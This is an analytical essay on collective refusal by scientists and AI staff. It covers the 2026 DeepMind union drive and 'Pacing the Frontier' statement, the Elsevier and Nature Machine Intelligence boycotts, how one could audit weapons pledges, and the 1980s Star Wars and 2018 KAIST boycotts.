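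OpenAI's staff had shown in November 2023 that a large group can stay united. After the board dismissed Altman, most of the employees threatened to resign, and within days he was back as chief executive. Several conditions made this unusually easy. As a commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out, the employees expected Microsoft to hire them and match their pay, so they had little to lose by resigning. Because most of the company had signed, nobody had to fear leaving alone. They were also trying to bring back their boss, whereas the signatories in 2026 were opposing theirs.

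No company is known to have made a similar offer to Google or OpenAI staff who objected to the Pentagon contracts. Imustaskforhelp argued that competitors could easily afford to hire them, which is probably true of the best researchers. But someone who expects to find work elsewhere still doesn't know whether their colleagues will leave too. A public offer to the whole group, like Microsoft's, gives everyone the same assurance at once.

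### The union drive at DeepMind

The clearest discussion of withholding work in 2026 was among staff at Google DeepMind. Employees in London have been trying to form a union since Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. The union has not published how many members it has there, so the share of London staff who support it cannot be worked out from the vote.

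They asked Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* also reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

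A research strike would put pressure on Google without anyone resigning. It would also be hard to punish, because research often fails and a manager could not easily tell a striker from a researcher whose work was going badly. Strikers could not easily tell whether their colleagues were taking part either, so they would have the same doubts about one another as the researchers in Turner's example. The staff were considering such strikes but had not promised to hold one, and none has been reported.

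DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. In a letter on 19 May it offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service for workplace disputes, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the two unions, the CWU and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. The company would be legally required to respect the result. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, also quotes the company's reply that it has "acted in good faith from the outset".

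Even if the union wins the ballot, it might not gain a say over military contracts. When DeepMind declined to recognise the union, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the company now argues that employees may negotiate only on such subjects, not on which contracts they work on. If that view prevails, staff would have to win their ethical demands through some other kind of pressure.

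The right to refuse projects is the demand closest to a refusal pledge. Someone who keeps a pledge today may have to give up their job, whereas an employee with this right could turn down a weapons project and stay. The right would not stop the project, because a manager could give the work to a willing colleague. But it would make promises like the one in 2018 easier to keep, and so perhaps more likely to be kept.

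Union supporters told Steinhorn that they have unusual leverage because DeepMind's researchers are scarce and the technology changes too fast for the company to train replacements easily. They have an interest in saying so, and Steinhorn's newsletter comes from a publisher that advocates for workers. The supporters also worry that this advantage is temporary, and want to organise before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. Sofia Liguori, who was part of the union drive until she resigned from DeepMind, thinks AI companies could not afford a strike, though she added that she was not saying one was close.

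Staff who want to organise openly have also faced restrictive contracts. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause retroactively. Similar restrictions prompted a joint open letter in 2024 from 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported.

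By 1 December 2026, the staff had neither a date for the ballot nor a right to refuse projects.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had the broadest support of the five texts, with 1,171 signatories, and caused the least conflict with employers. It concerns the speed of AI development, not military contracts. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress so much that people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need a way to buy time, but that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

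The signatories ask the US government only to support the development of those tools. They do not ask for a slowdown now, and they do not promise to slow their own work or to stop if the tools are never built. A researcher who signs can therefore keep automating AI research without breaking any promise.

Executives could sign the July statement without giving up a customer or a project, which probably helps to explain who signed. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The February letter, by contrast, put its signatories at odds with any executive who wanted a Pentagon contract.

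The two letters also treat competition differently. In February, the employees thought Google and OpenAI could resist the pressure if each knew where the other stood. By July, the signatories were saying companies could not slow down together without new tools, and they wanted a government to help create them. Governments can inspect companies and penalise those that break an agreement, which employees cannot do. But the US government had applied the pressure in the earlier dispute, so asking it for help made sense only because the subject was different.

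John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He added that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Several of the other executives who signed have the authority to begin that work at their own companies, though the statement does not oblige them to.

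## How often researchers keep pledges to refuse

The joint letters of 2026 contained no promise that a signatory could break. The best evidence on how many people keep pledges that do contain such a promise comes from a boycott of Elsevier, a large publisher of scientific journals. Papers carry their authors' names, so outsiders could check what the signatories did. Outsiders can barely check this for the 2018 weapons pledge, even for a few famous executives.

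### The boycott of Elsevier

The boycott of Elsevier began in 2012 after the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the company in a blog post. Supporters objected to Elsevier's high prices, its sale of journals in large bundles, and its attempts to restrict the free exchange of information. Nearly 16,000 researchers signed the boycott statement, and over 80% of them promised not to publish in Elsevier's journals. Many also promised not to review or edit for them. These promises make the statement a refusal pledge, though people often call it a petition.

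About four years later, the University of Leuven psychologists Heyman, Moors and Storms checked whether signatories had kept the promise not to publish. Their paper, *On the Cost of Knowledge* (2016), covered chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signatories in each field. They compiled each person's publications from sources such as Google Scholar, LinkedIn and laboratory websites. Where they could, they compared the date a journal received a paper with the date its author signed, so that papers submitted before signing would not count as breaches.

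| What the signatories did after signing | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Unknown, because the researchers could not identify them | 21% |
| Published nothing, as far as the researchers could find | 19% |
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published only elsewhere | 37% |

Only the last two groups count toward the compliance rate, because people who published nothing had no occasion to break the promise, and nobody knows what the unidentified signatories did. The last two groups make up 23% + 37% = 60% of the sample. Of the people in them, about 38% (23/60) broke the promise and about 62% (37/60) kept it.

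Using all signatories as the denominator can make the boycott look better or worse, because it includes people whose conduct doesn't show whether they kept the pledge. A supporter could say that only 23% broke their word, and a critic could say that only 37% kept it. The compliance rate also depends on the unidentified 21%. Assuming they all published, the rate would be 72% (58/81) if they all avoided Elsevier and 46% (37/81) if they all published with it.

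Heyman and colleagues thought the 38% figure was too harsh, for several reasons. Some signatories may not have known that Elsevier owned a journal, since it had acquired titles such as *Cell* and *Neuron* by buying another publisher. Others may have thought that publishing an open-access article in an Elsevier journal was consistent with the boycott. Most importantly, co-authors often don't choose the journal. In psychology and chemistry, the first and last names on a paper usually belong to the lead investigator and the supervisor, who tend to make that choice. Signatories were in neither position in 46% of the psychology cases and 65% of the chemistry cases.

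This may explain most of the difference between the two fields. Elsevier published work by 29% of the chemists and 17% of the psychologists. If the figures on author position apply equally to people and papers, about 10% of the chemists and 9% of the psychologists published there as sole, first or last author.

The figure could also understate how often signatories broke the promise. It covers four years at most, and more signatories will have given in since. It leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected or were still considering, although submitting one goes against the spirit of the promise. When a paper's history lacked the necessary dates, the researchers gave its author the benefit of the doubt, even where a breach seemed fairly obvious.

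A single Elsevier paper counted as a breach, however many papers the signatory had published elsewhere. Suppose a signatory publishes ten papers in four years and has a 95% chance of avoiding Elsevier each time. The chance of avoiding it all ten times is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so roughly 40% of such signatories would count as having broken the pledge. A breach rate of 38% is therefore compatible with signatories who kept the pledge for nearly every paper.

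The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge changed behaviour. The signers' rate of 38% would suggest that signing had an effect if 60% of similar chemists and psychologists who never signed had published with Elsevier over the same period, but no effect if 38% of them had.

Heyman and colleagues interpret the result as a social dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting but everyone loses if all of them do. A signatory might keep publishing in Elsevier's prestigious journals to help their career, while hoping that the others will stay away and force the company to change. This is plausible, but the researchers examined publication lists and did not ask signatories for their reasons. Their data cannot distinguish a calculating free rider from a junior co-author who gave way to a supervisor.

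They doubted that individual promises would achieve much more. If 37% of the signatories in every field were clearly keeping the promise, that would be about 5,000 people, a tiny share of the world's scientists. They were more hopeful about universities acting together. The association of Dutch universities launched its own boycott in 2015, asking journal editors to resign, and soon reached an open-access agreement with Elsevier.

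### The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

AI researchers made a similar promise in 2018, a few months before the weapons pledge. The publisher Springer Nature had announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge its readers. Signatories promised not to submit papers to it, review for it or edit it. According to Retraction Watch, a site that covers problems in scientific publishing, 2,160 people signed within three days. About 3,000 had signed by 15 May, according to the magazine *Science*, quoted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

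This promise was unusually easy to keep. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that "virtually all" of the field's outlets were already open, so signatories gave up only one journal, which did not yet exist. Employers did not prevent them from keeping the promise either. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) cited sources who said that 23 DeepMind researchers had signed, and the company let its researchers decide where to publish.

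Tom Dietterich, the Oregon State University professor who coordinated the boycott, told Retraction Watch that he hoped to keep an expensive closed journal from becoming established in the field. The journal went ahead and has done well. Its recent papers average about 21 citations a year, according to Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the signatories who later wrote for the journal, though anyone with the list of names could make one from its tables of contents. The journal could have succeeded even if every signatory kept the pledge, because its publisher wanted it to connect different fields, and biologists or physicists who use machine learning could have filled its pages. If that happened, the boycott failed because other researchers replaced the signatories.

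### What carries over to weapons work

The Elsevier signatories risked less than someone who refuses an assignment at work, because nobody immediately loses a salary for declining to submit a paper. Henry Cohn, commenting on Aaronson's post *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum*, judged the risk minimal even for junior researchers, because there were enough other journals. Tal Yarkoni, who signed in 2012, wrote four years later that the boycott had made essentially no difference to his professional life, except that on two or three occasions he had to think a little longer about where to send a paper. Heyman and colleagues thought the burden could be more serious, since universities reward publication in prestigious journals.

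The greater personal sacrifice will probably make researchers less likely to keep pledges to refuse weapons work, but two things could make them more likely to. People may give up more to avoid helping to kill someone than to protest against subscription prices. Well-known AI researchers can also find another job more easily than most scientists.

Researchers are likely to keep fewer pledges when they can break them in secret. If a signatory of the Elsevier boycott publishes in an Elsevier journal, colleagues may notice because the paper carries the signatory's name. Peer review is confidential, so it is more like classified work. Yarkoni twice agreed to review a paper for an Elsevier journal because he thought hardly anyone else had the expertise, and outsiders know about these exceptions only because he wrote about them.

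The hardest difference to account for between the Elsevier and weapons pledges is the employer's role. A middle author who dislikes the choice of journal can take their name off the paper and keep their job, but an engineer whose company sells a general model to the military may have to resign to avoid contributing. The Elsevier study therefore can't be used to predict how many people will keep the weapons pledge. It does show that many people can break a public promise within four years, even when most of them could keep it with little sacrifice.

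### How an audit of the 2018 pledge could work

The Leuven researchers' method could be adapted to weapons pledges. An auditor would sample several hundred people from the Future of Life Institute's list, excluding those whose jobs are unrelated to AI or robotics. Before looking at anyone's record, the auditor would write down what counts as a breach under the narrow and broad readings of "support". Two people would then classify each signatory separately and settle their disagreements. The sample should come from copies of the list saved in 2018, if any exist, because the current list doesn't show when people signed, and a recent signatory may have left weapons work before signing.

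| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventors of systems that select or attack targets | Secret inventions and unpatented software |
| Papers | Authors who work for weapons companies | Unpublished work, and later uses of published methods |
| Funding statements | Grants from defence agencies | Whether the research contributed to a weapon |
| Job histories | Moves to weapons companies or military laboratories | What the person did there |

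Some of these traces are easy to find. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that researchers at Helsing, a German company that makes armed drones with AI, have co-authored papers at major AI conferences. A signatory who joined such a company might be listed on a paper under its name. The auditor would still have to find out whether the company's drones choose their own targets, because the pledge does not cover every armed drone.

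Using funding statements to detect broken pledges would produce many false alarms. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI spending rose from $269 million to about $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023, according to figures that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite, and made up 95% of all federal AI funding. Much of what defence agencies fund is called basic research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that this label gives scientists moral cover while their work still serves military aims, and they note that some calls for proposals favoured projects that would train students "for the defense workforce". Their argument is a good reason to investigate such grants, but the 2018 pledge does not forbid military money, so a grant alone does not show that a researcher broke it.

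An employer's contracts are an even cruder sign of whether a researcher has kept a pledge. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, matched the employers of 160 American AI professionals to government records and found that 63% worked for a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Among those who said they had ever worked for an organisation with such contracts, half had been directly involved in the work. An audit that relied on employers' contracts would therefore misjudge many people, at least on the narrow reading of a pledge.

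The audit's worst problem is that refusals leave hardly any trace. A chemist who avoids Elsevier publishes elsewhere, which proves that the promise was kept, but an engineer who turns down a weapons project leaves the same record as a colleague who was never offered one. Suppose an audit of 500 signatories finds that 10 broke the pledge. The breach rate is 50% if 20 signatories had the chance to do weapons work, but only 5% if 200 had it. Patents and papers don't show how many had the chance.

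The auditor would have to ask signatories, in confidence, whether anyone had offered them work they had pledged to refuse, and what they did. Those who had accepted it would be the least likely to reply, and some could not legally discuss it. To learn whether the pledge had made any difference, the auditor would also need to survey similar researchers who never signed. Even with incomplete replies, the audit would establish a minimum number of breaches, which no one has now.

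### What AI staff say they would do

Surveys offer weaker evidence, because saying that one would refuse is even easier than signing a pledge. For the most relevant survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned 524 researchers in September and October 2019, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Among those who opposed it strongly or somewhat, three-quarters said they would avoid the project if their own organisation took on such work, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to.

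Aiken and colleagues found AI professionals much less willing to resign in spring 2020, when they asked each participant about one of five imaginary Pentagon projects. In the two battlefield versions, the employer was considering a bid to build augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The most common response was to avoid working on the project, while resigning, protesting in public and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices across all five versions. 42% were willing to work on the headset meant only for American forces, compared with 86% for a project to predict extreme weather in the United States.

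The two surveys are compatible because they asked about different work, a headset in one and a weapon that chooses whom to kill in the other. Their samples also differed. Zhang's respondents were more likely to be academics than the people who did not reply, and professors risk little by threatening to resign over weapons work, since their universities are unlikely to take any on. Aiken's respondents worked in industry, but only 4% of those invited took part, and about 20 people saw each version of the project.

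A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, reached 1,178 software engineers in 2021. According to *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET cautions that RAND measured comfort, and that people may work on things they are uncomfortable with.

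Google's classified contract in 2026 was a partial test of such intentions. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (October 2026), quoting the BBC, reported that some DeepMind staff had resigned over military uses of their work. The known departures are far below 31% of the staff. The comparison is imperfect, because Google had agreed to supply a general model rather than build an autonomous weapon, and some people may have privately threatened to leave. It still suggests that survey answers overstate how many people will quit when their employer's involvement is indirect.

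No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI staff what they would do if their employer assigned them military work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 respondents, but they answered in mid-2024 and the main results concern the risks and benefits they see in AI. Research on the companies is also thin. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) identifies only one contemporary study of how much ethics affects AI firms' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

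The closest current evidence comes from people about to enter the industry. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and compared their stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Of respondents told that a company they had applied to was involved in something they objected to, military or otherwise, only 55% said they were less likely to apply there. Students commonly argued that somebody else would take the job anyway.

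The sample is small, and none of the respondents was yet refusing a manager's order. They guessed that only 17% of their field shared a concern about military work, when 30% of respondents did. If AI company employees make the same mistake, each will expect fewer colleagues to join them in refusing than actually would.

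## Why the 1980s boycott of Star Wars research did not stop it

In 1986 the Pentagon argued that if physicists refused to work on Star Wars, somebody else would do it. Students later made the same argument to Abdalla and colleagues about turning down jobs. By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed the Star Wars pledge, including most of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) went ahead without them and continued after President Reagan, who had started it, left office.

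Reagan proposed Star Wars in March 1983, asking scientists for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Both superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, so the shield would probably have had to stop thousands of them without missing one, as Thomsen explains in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). The Pentagon planned to spend $26 billion on research over five years. In 1984 it opened an Office of Innovative Science and Technology under James Ionson to bring in universities and small companies.

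Ionson's office soon boasted of an "immediate and overwhelming" response from academics and others, as quoted in Steve Nadis's article on the boycott in Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988). The boast helped provoke the pledge, which opponents at Cornell and the University of Illinois started as separate petitions in 1985 and later merged.

### The replacement arithmetic

Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact, because the vast majority of signatories worked in fields that were "not germane" to SDI. Colonel Leon DeLorme, a spokesman for the SDI office, added that researchers had sent its university division 3,000 unsolicited proposals since the start of 1986. The division had enough money for only 10% of them.

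Ten per cent of the 3,000 proposals is 300 projects. More than 2,700 applicants, or over 90%, would have had to withdraw before one of those projects went unfilled. The signatories had promised not to apply, so if they kept their word, all 3,000 proposals came from people who had not signed.

Refusal could still have lowered the quality of the research. Suppose the office could rank all 3,000 proposals correctly and would normally fund the best 300. If half the applicants withdrew at random, about 150 of the best 300 would remain. The office would fill the other places with proposals ranked roughly 301 to 600, which it would otherwise have rejected.

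Ionson had originally said his orders were to get "the most brilliant minds in our country" involved. After many of them refused, according to Nadis, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. That seems less plausible for a missile shield, which nobody knew how to build, than for routine measurements.

The arithmetic assumes that every applicant is competent and could do any of the projects, but a laser specialist cannot replace a software specialist. If only five groups in the country can build a certain laser and the programme needs three of them, three refusals leave one project undone, however many proposals arrive in other fields. DeLorme's total does not show whether any field was that short of people.

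The total is also doubtful. Ionson had already claimed over 3,000 proposals in October 1985, when The Michigan Daily (1985) quoted him saying each represented about three researchers. Either a second batch of the same size arrived within months, or the office was repeating an old number. If the number was old, some applicants may have signed the pledge after applying. But three researchers per proposal would mean that up to 9,000 people were interested in the money, more than had signed the pledge.

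David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel in 1985, argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew the shield could not be trusted refused to take part. He was right, but getting everyone to refuse is hard when there are ten applicants for each grant. Refusal is more effective when few people can do the work. Nadis cites 18 prominent West German scientists who refused in 1957 to work on a proposed atomic bomb, and says their protest ended the project. He gives them too much credit, since West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons.

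A complete boycott by universities would also have left most of SDI untouched. Robert Krinsky, writing in the same issue of Science for the People, put SDI's funding of universities at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, in 1982 dollars. The 1987 figure is about 3% of the programme's budget that year. Companies and government laboratories did most of the rest of the work, and the pledge was written for university staff. University funding grew more than fivefold in the boycott's first year. It fell by about a quarter in 1987, but a shortage of applicants probably did not cause the drop, because the office was turning most of them away.

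British scientists circulated their own version of the pledge, which also failed to stop the research. By November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that received it had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. By then Britain had won £25.7 million in SDI contracts, including £8 million for government laboratories. In December the US defence secretary brought another $10 million of work.

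### Whether SDI needed the people who signed

Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, agreed with the signatories about SDI but supported Ionson's claim that most of them worked in the wrong fields. In a letter that Physics Today printed in April 1986, he called the programme ill conceived and a waste of money. But he thought many of the signatories were extremely unlikely ever to do SDI research, and that it was hypocritical to make a show of self-restraint to tell others what not to do.

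Michael Weissman and John Kogut, who had started the Illinois petition, replied that nobody had claimed most signatories would soon get SDI money. But both men were eligible for it. Kogut was looking for funds to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had advised the defence contractor Rockwell on infrared detectors. They added that nearly all the senior signatories had risked irritating the agencies that funded them, and that nearly all the junior ones had drastically limited their job prospects.

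Weissman and Kogut answered the charge of hypocrisy better than they answered Ionson. A physicist who risks a grant to make a public statement is not being hypocritical, but if that physicist studies galaxies, the SDI office does not lose a worker. In Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986), Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that very little SDI research was basic research and that he believed only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed.

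Many physicists who opposed deploying SDI still approved of research on it. Hart Research polled 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. Respondents opposed deployment by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. A physicist who held both views could accept an SDI grant in good conscience, so the SDI office could replace boycotters with critics of the system as well as supporters.

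### Prestige and votes in Congress

The organisers could also succeed without a shortage of applicants if Congress ended the programme. Kogut told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* (1986), that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reassess the programme and scuttle it. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a guide to research ethics, notes that if the signatories had only wanted to refuse the money, they could have done so silently.

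The boycotters had good reason to think that the programme wanted their prestige. In March 1985 Ionson told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to be more generous. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (Physics Today, 1985) reported a speech in which MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this manipulative and said that SDI research at MIT should not count as an endorsement by the university. Three years later, Ionson called the suggestion that his office had been founded partly to win support on campuses "garbage, absolute garbage" (Charles, *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, 1988).

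Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines how the boycott's supporters crossed the boundary between science and politics. She argues that the language they chose helped them challenge military research at universities while also shaping identities that fitted existing institutions. The pledge's wording is consistent with her account. The signatories spoke as "working scientists and engineers" and began with the technical judgment that no shield could reliably protect the population, which gave their appeal to Congress an authority that ordinary citizens lacked. They also refused money from only one programme, so a professor could sign without rejecting military funding in general or giving up normal university life.

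Congress did become less willing to fund the programme. It cut Reagan's request for 1987 by more than a quarter, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* (1987), expected a similar cut to the next year's request, from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less. But $3.9 billion would still have been more than the year before, and about four times what the government spent on such research in 1983. Congress was slowing the programme's growth, which was Kogut's immediate aim, but it was not ending the programme.

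The best testimony that the boycott had an effect comes from Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI. In the autumn of 1985 he said that only a few "sincere diehards" still opposed the program. A year later he told an interviewer that the signature campaign against it was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signatories on his side. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate his opponents' success, so this admission deserves more weight than his office's claim in October 1987 that the campaign had "absolutely no impact". However, he did not say that the campaign had cost the program any money.

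Congressional staff were no more precise about the boycott's effect. One told Nadis that support for SDI had become very thin, but could not say how much of the change the boycott had caused. Others called the boycott the biggest thing so far in the debate. Nadis was writing for an antiwar magazine, under a headline about how scientists were stopping SDI, so he may have sought out people who thought the boycott was working.

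The cuts have several other explanations. In March 1987, Senators J. Bennett Johnston and William Proxmire, drawing on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, reported that a near-term system would destroy at most 16% of incoming Soviet warheads. A month later, an American Physical Society study found that scientists would need at least ten years of intensive work to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. Scribner adds that many members of Congress were angry about the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Money was also tight, and SDI had become the largest federal research programme.

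Congress made the cut for 1987 before the two technical reports came out, so the boycott could have had more influence that year than the next. But legislators also had scientific advice from their own Office of Technology Assessment, which had raised serious questions about the programme. The boycott probably gave SDI's opponents in Congress some help, but nobody can put a dollar figure on its effect.

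The boycott made less impression on the public. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, the share of Americans who thought a system like Star Wars could work fell only from 62% in January 1985 to 58% in November, after the pledge had spread to many campuses. When Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the Cornell organisers, spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas, she found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

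### The objection from academic freedom

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineering professor, had deep concerns about SDI but objected to the campaign against it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he argued that academics rightly judge the quality of each other's work, and that these judgments affect what they choose to study. He thought it would damage universities if colleagues also began to judge which causes were just and pressured one another for reasons other than academic merit.

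Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* (1987), replied that the administration and Congress were also applying political pressure by deciding to fund SDI. He thought scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists so. He agreed with Ruina that organised resistance could harm academic life, but considered a runaway nuclear arms race much worse.

Ruina's concern is most convincing for junior staff. In a department where most professors have signed the pledge, a young physicist who wants an SDI grant may need their votes to get a permanent post. Opponents of SDI also feared reprisals. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 1985 that he was not keen to fund researchers who openly rejected the Pentagon's aims, even for basic research. Gordon Kane, a Michigan physicist who hoped his colleagues would not apply for SDI money, said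 he was trying not to pressure them. He also had the impression that engineers at his university would be punished if they spoke out against the programme.

Professors were free to accept SDI money as well as to refuse it. In October 1985 a large majority of the Tufts University faculty voted that SDI research should not take place on campus. The administration ignored the vote, saying that it did not prohibit any kind of faculty research. Even at Cornell, where Gronlund and David Wright had begun their campaign, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy was using SDI money in 1988 to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

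### Scientists who could not turn down a grant

A professor who refused an SDI grant kept the same job and salary and could look for another sponsor. But refusing could still leave the professor short of research money, because other funding was getting scarce. Elliott Lieb, a Princeton professor quoted in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), thought the boycott would probably hurt the individual researchers who refused.

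Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had much less choice, because they usually had little control over where their money came from. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, said the university pledge would not suit them. Most laboratory staff never had to solicit funds, so promising not to would mean nothing, and promising not to work on SDI could amount to offering to resign.

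Hohenberg and 13 others therefore sponsored a different text, a petition to Congress. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, dated 19 June, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future. They warned that more limited defences would escalate the arms race, and urged Congress to keep SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research". They did not ask Congress to end the research. Nor did they promise to refuse any work, so a signatory could design an SDI laser without breaking any commitment in the letter.

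The sponsors promised to try to stop anyone from attributing views to the signatories that the letter did not state. They also let former laboratory staff sign, and six of the 14 sponsors were retired or identified by a former post. More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories eventually signed, including present or former directors of Los Alamos and Brookhaven.

This letter may have helped the campaign in Congress as much as the pledge did. Some of its signatories worked at laboratories deeply involved in SDI, which made them harder to dismiss as outsiders. A Senate aide told Nadis that some scientists had said they would not work on SDI, while others had said, "We work on it, but we're very concerned." The combination persuaded people in Congress that the administration had oversold the programme.

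A few employees gave up their positions. Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job at the defence contractor Sparta in 1987, after 27 years of defence research, because he had concluded that an early version of the shield could only support a first strike. Roy Woodruff stepped down as an associate director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in October 1985. He objected to what he considered overoptimistic reports to top officials about the laboratory's X-ray laser, though he still supported research on it. He said the laboratory then demoted him to an entry-level analyst's post. Parnas, by contrast, kept his job as a professor when he resigned from the SDI panel.

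### Whether the signatories kept their word

Nobody appears to have published a compliance rate for the Star Wars pledge. An auditor could have compared the organisers' lists with the sponsors that scientists named in their papers. Leuven psychologists later used publication records in a similar way to estimate compliance with the Elsevier boycott at about 62%.

Nadis profiled scientists who had turned down military work. Harrison Barrett, an Arizona physicist, moved from optical computing to medical imaging after 20 years because the military had become so interested in optical computing. Probstein, an MIT mechanical engineer and missile expert, refused SDI money even though other funding was scarce. But Nadis chose people because they had refused, and he does not say which of them had signed the pledge, so his examples cannot show how often signatories broke it.

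Many signatories would have had no chance to break their pledge for years. About 2,800 of the 6,500 were graduate students, who often work on their adviser's grant. The American Physical Society asks whether it is misleading for such a student to pledge to refuse SDI money when they had no intention of applying for any. The pledge would not be misleading as a statement of opinion, but the programme would not lose a researcher because of it.

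The Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz thought boycotts and petitions were a good start, but that signing them was relatively easy and caused most people little discomfort. He had stopped teaching physics to students majoring in physics or engineering, to avoid training future weapons makers, and called on other physicists to do the same.

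## What became of the Korean university boycott and the pledge against a Muslim registry

The Star Wars signatories spent years trying to sway Congress, and nobody can measure what effect they had. In April 2018 a far smaller group, 57 professors, asked the South Korean university KAIST for a promise and got it five days after going public. They had asked for nothing more, and KAIST kept its military laboratory and its partner in the arms industry.

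### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST and the defence company Hanwha Systems opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018, with 25 researchers from the university. In *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun (2018) described the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms".

Toby Walsh first tried to settle the matter privately. He and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. As far as Stuart Russell knew, neither got an answer. Hsu reports in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh waited two weeks before asking other researchers to sign a public letter. Russell usually had misgivings about boycotts but thought this one was appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against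 such weapons.

The letter came out on 4 April. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, worked in 30 countries, none of them South Korea. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The boycott covered the whole university, so it would also have cut off many scientists who had nothing to do with the centre.

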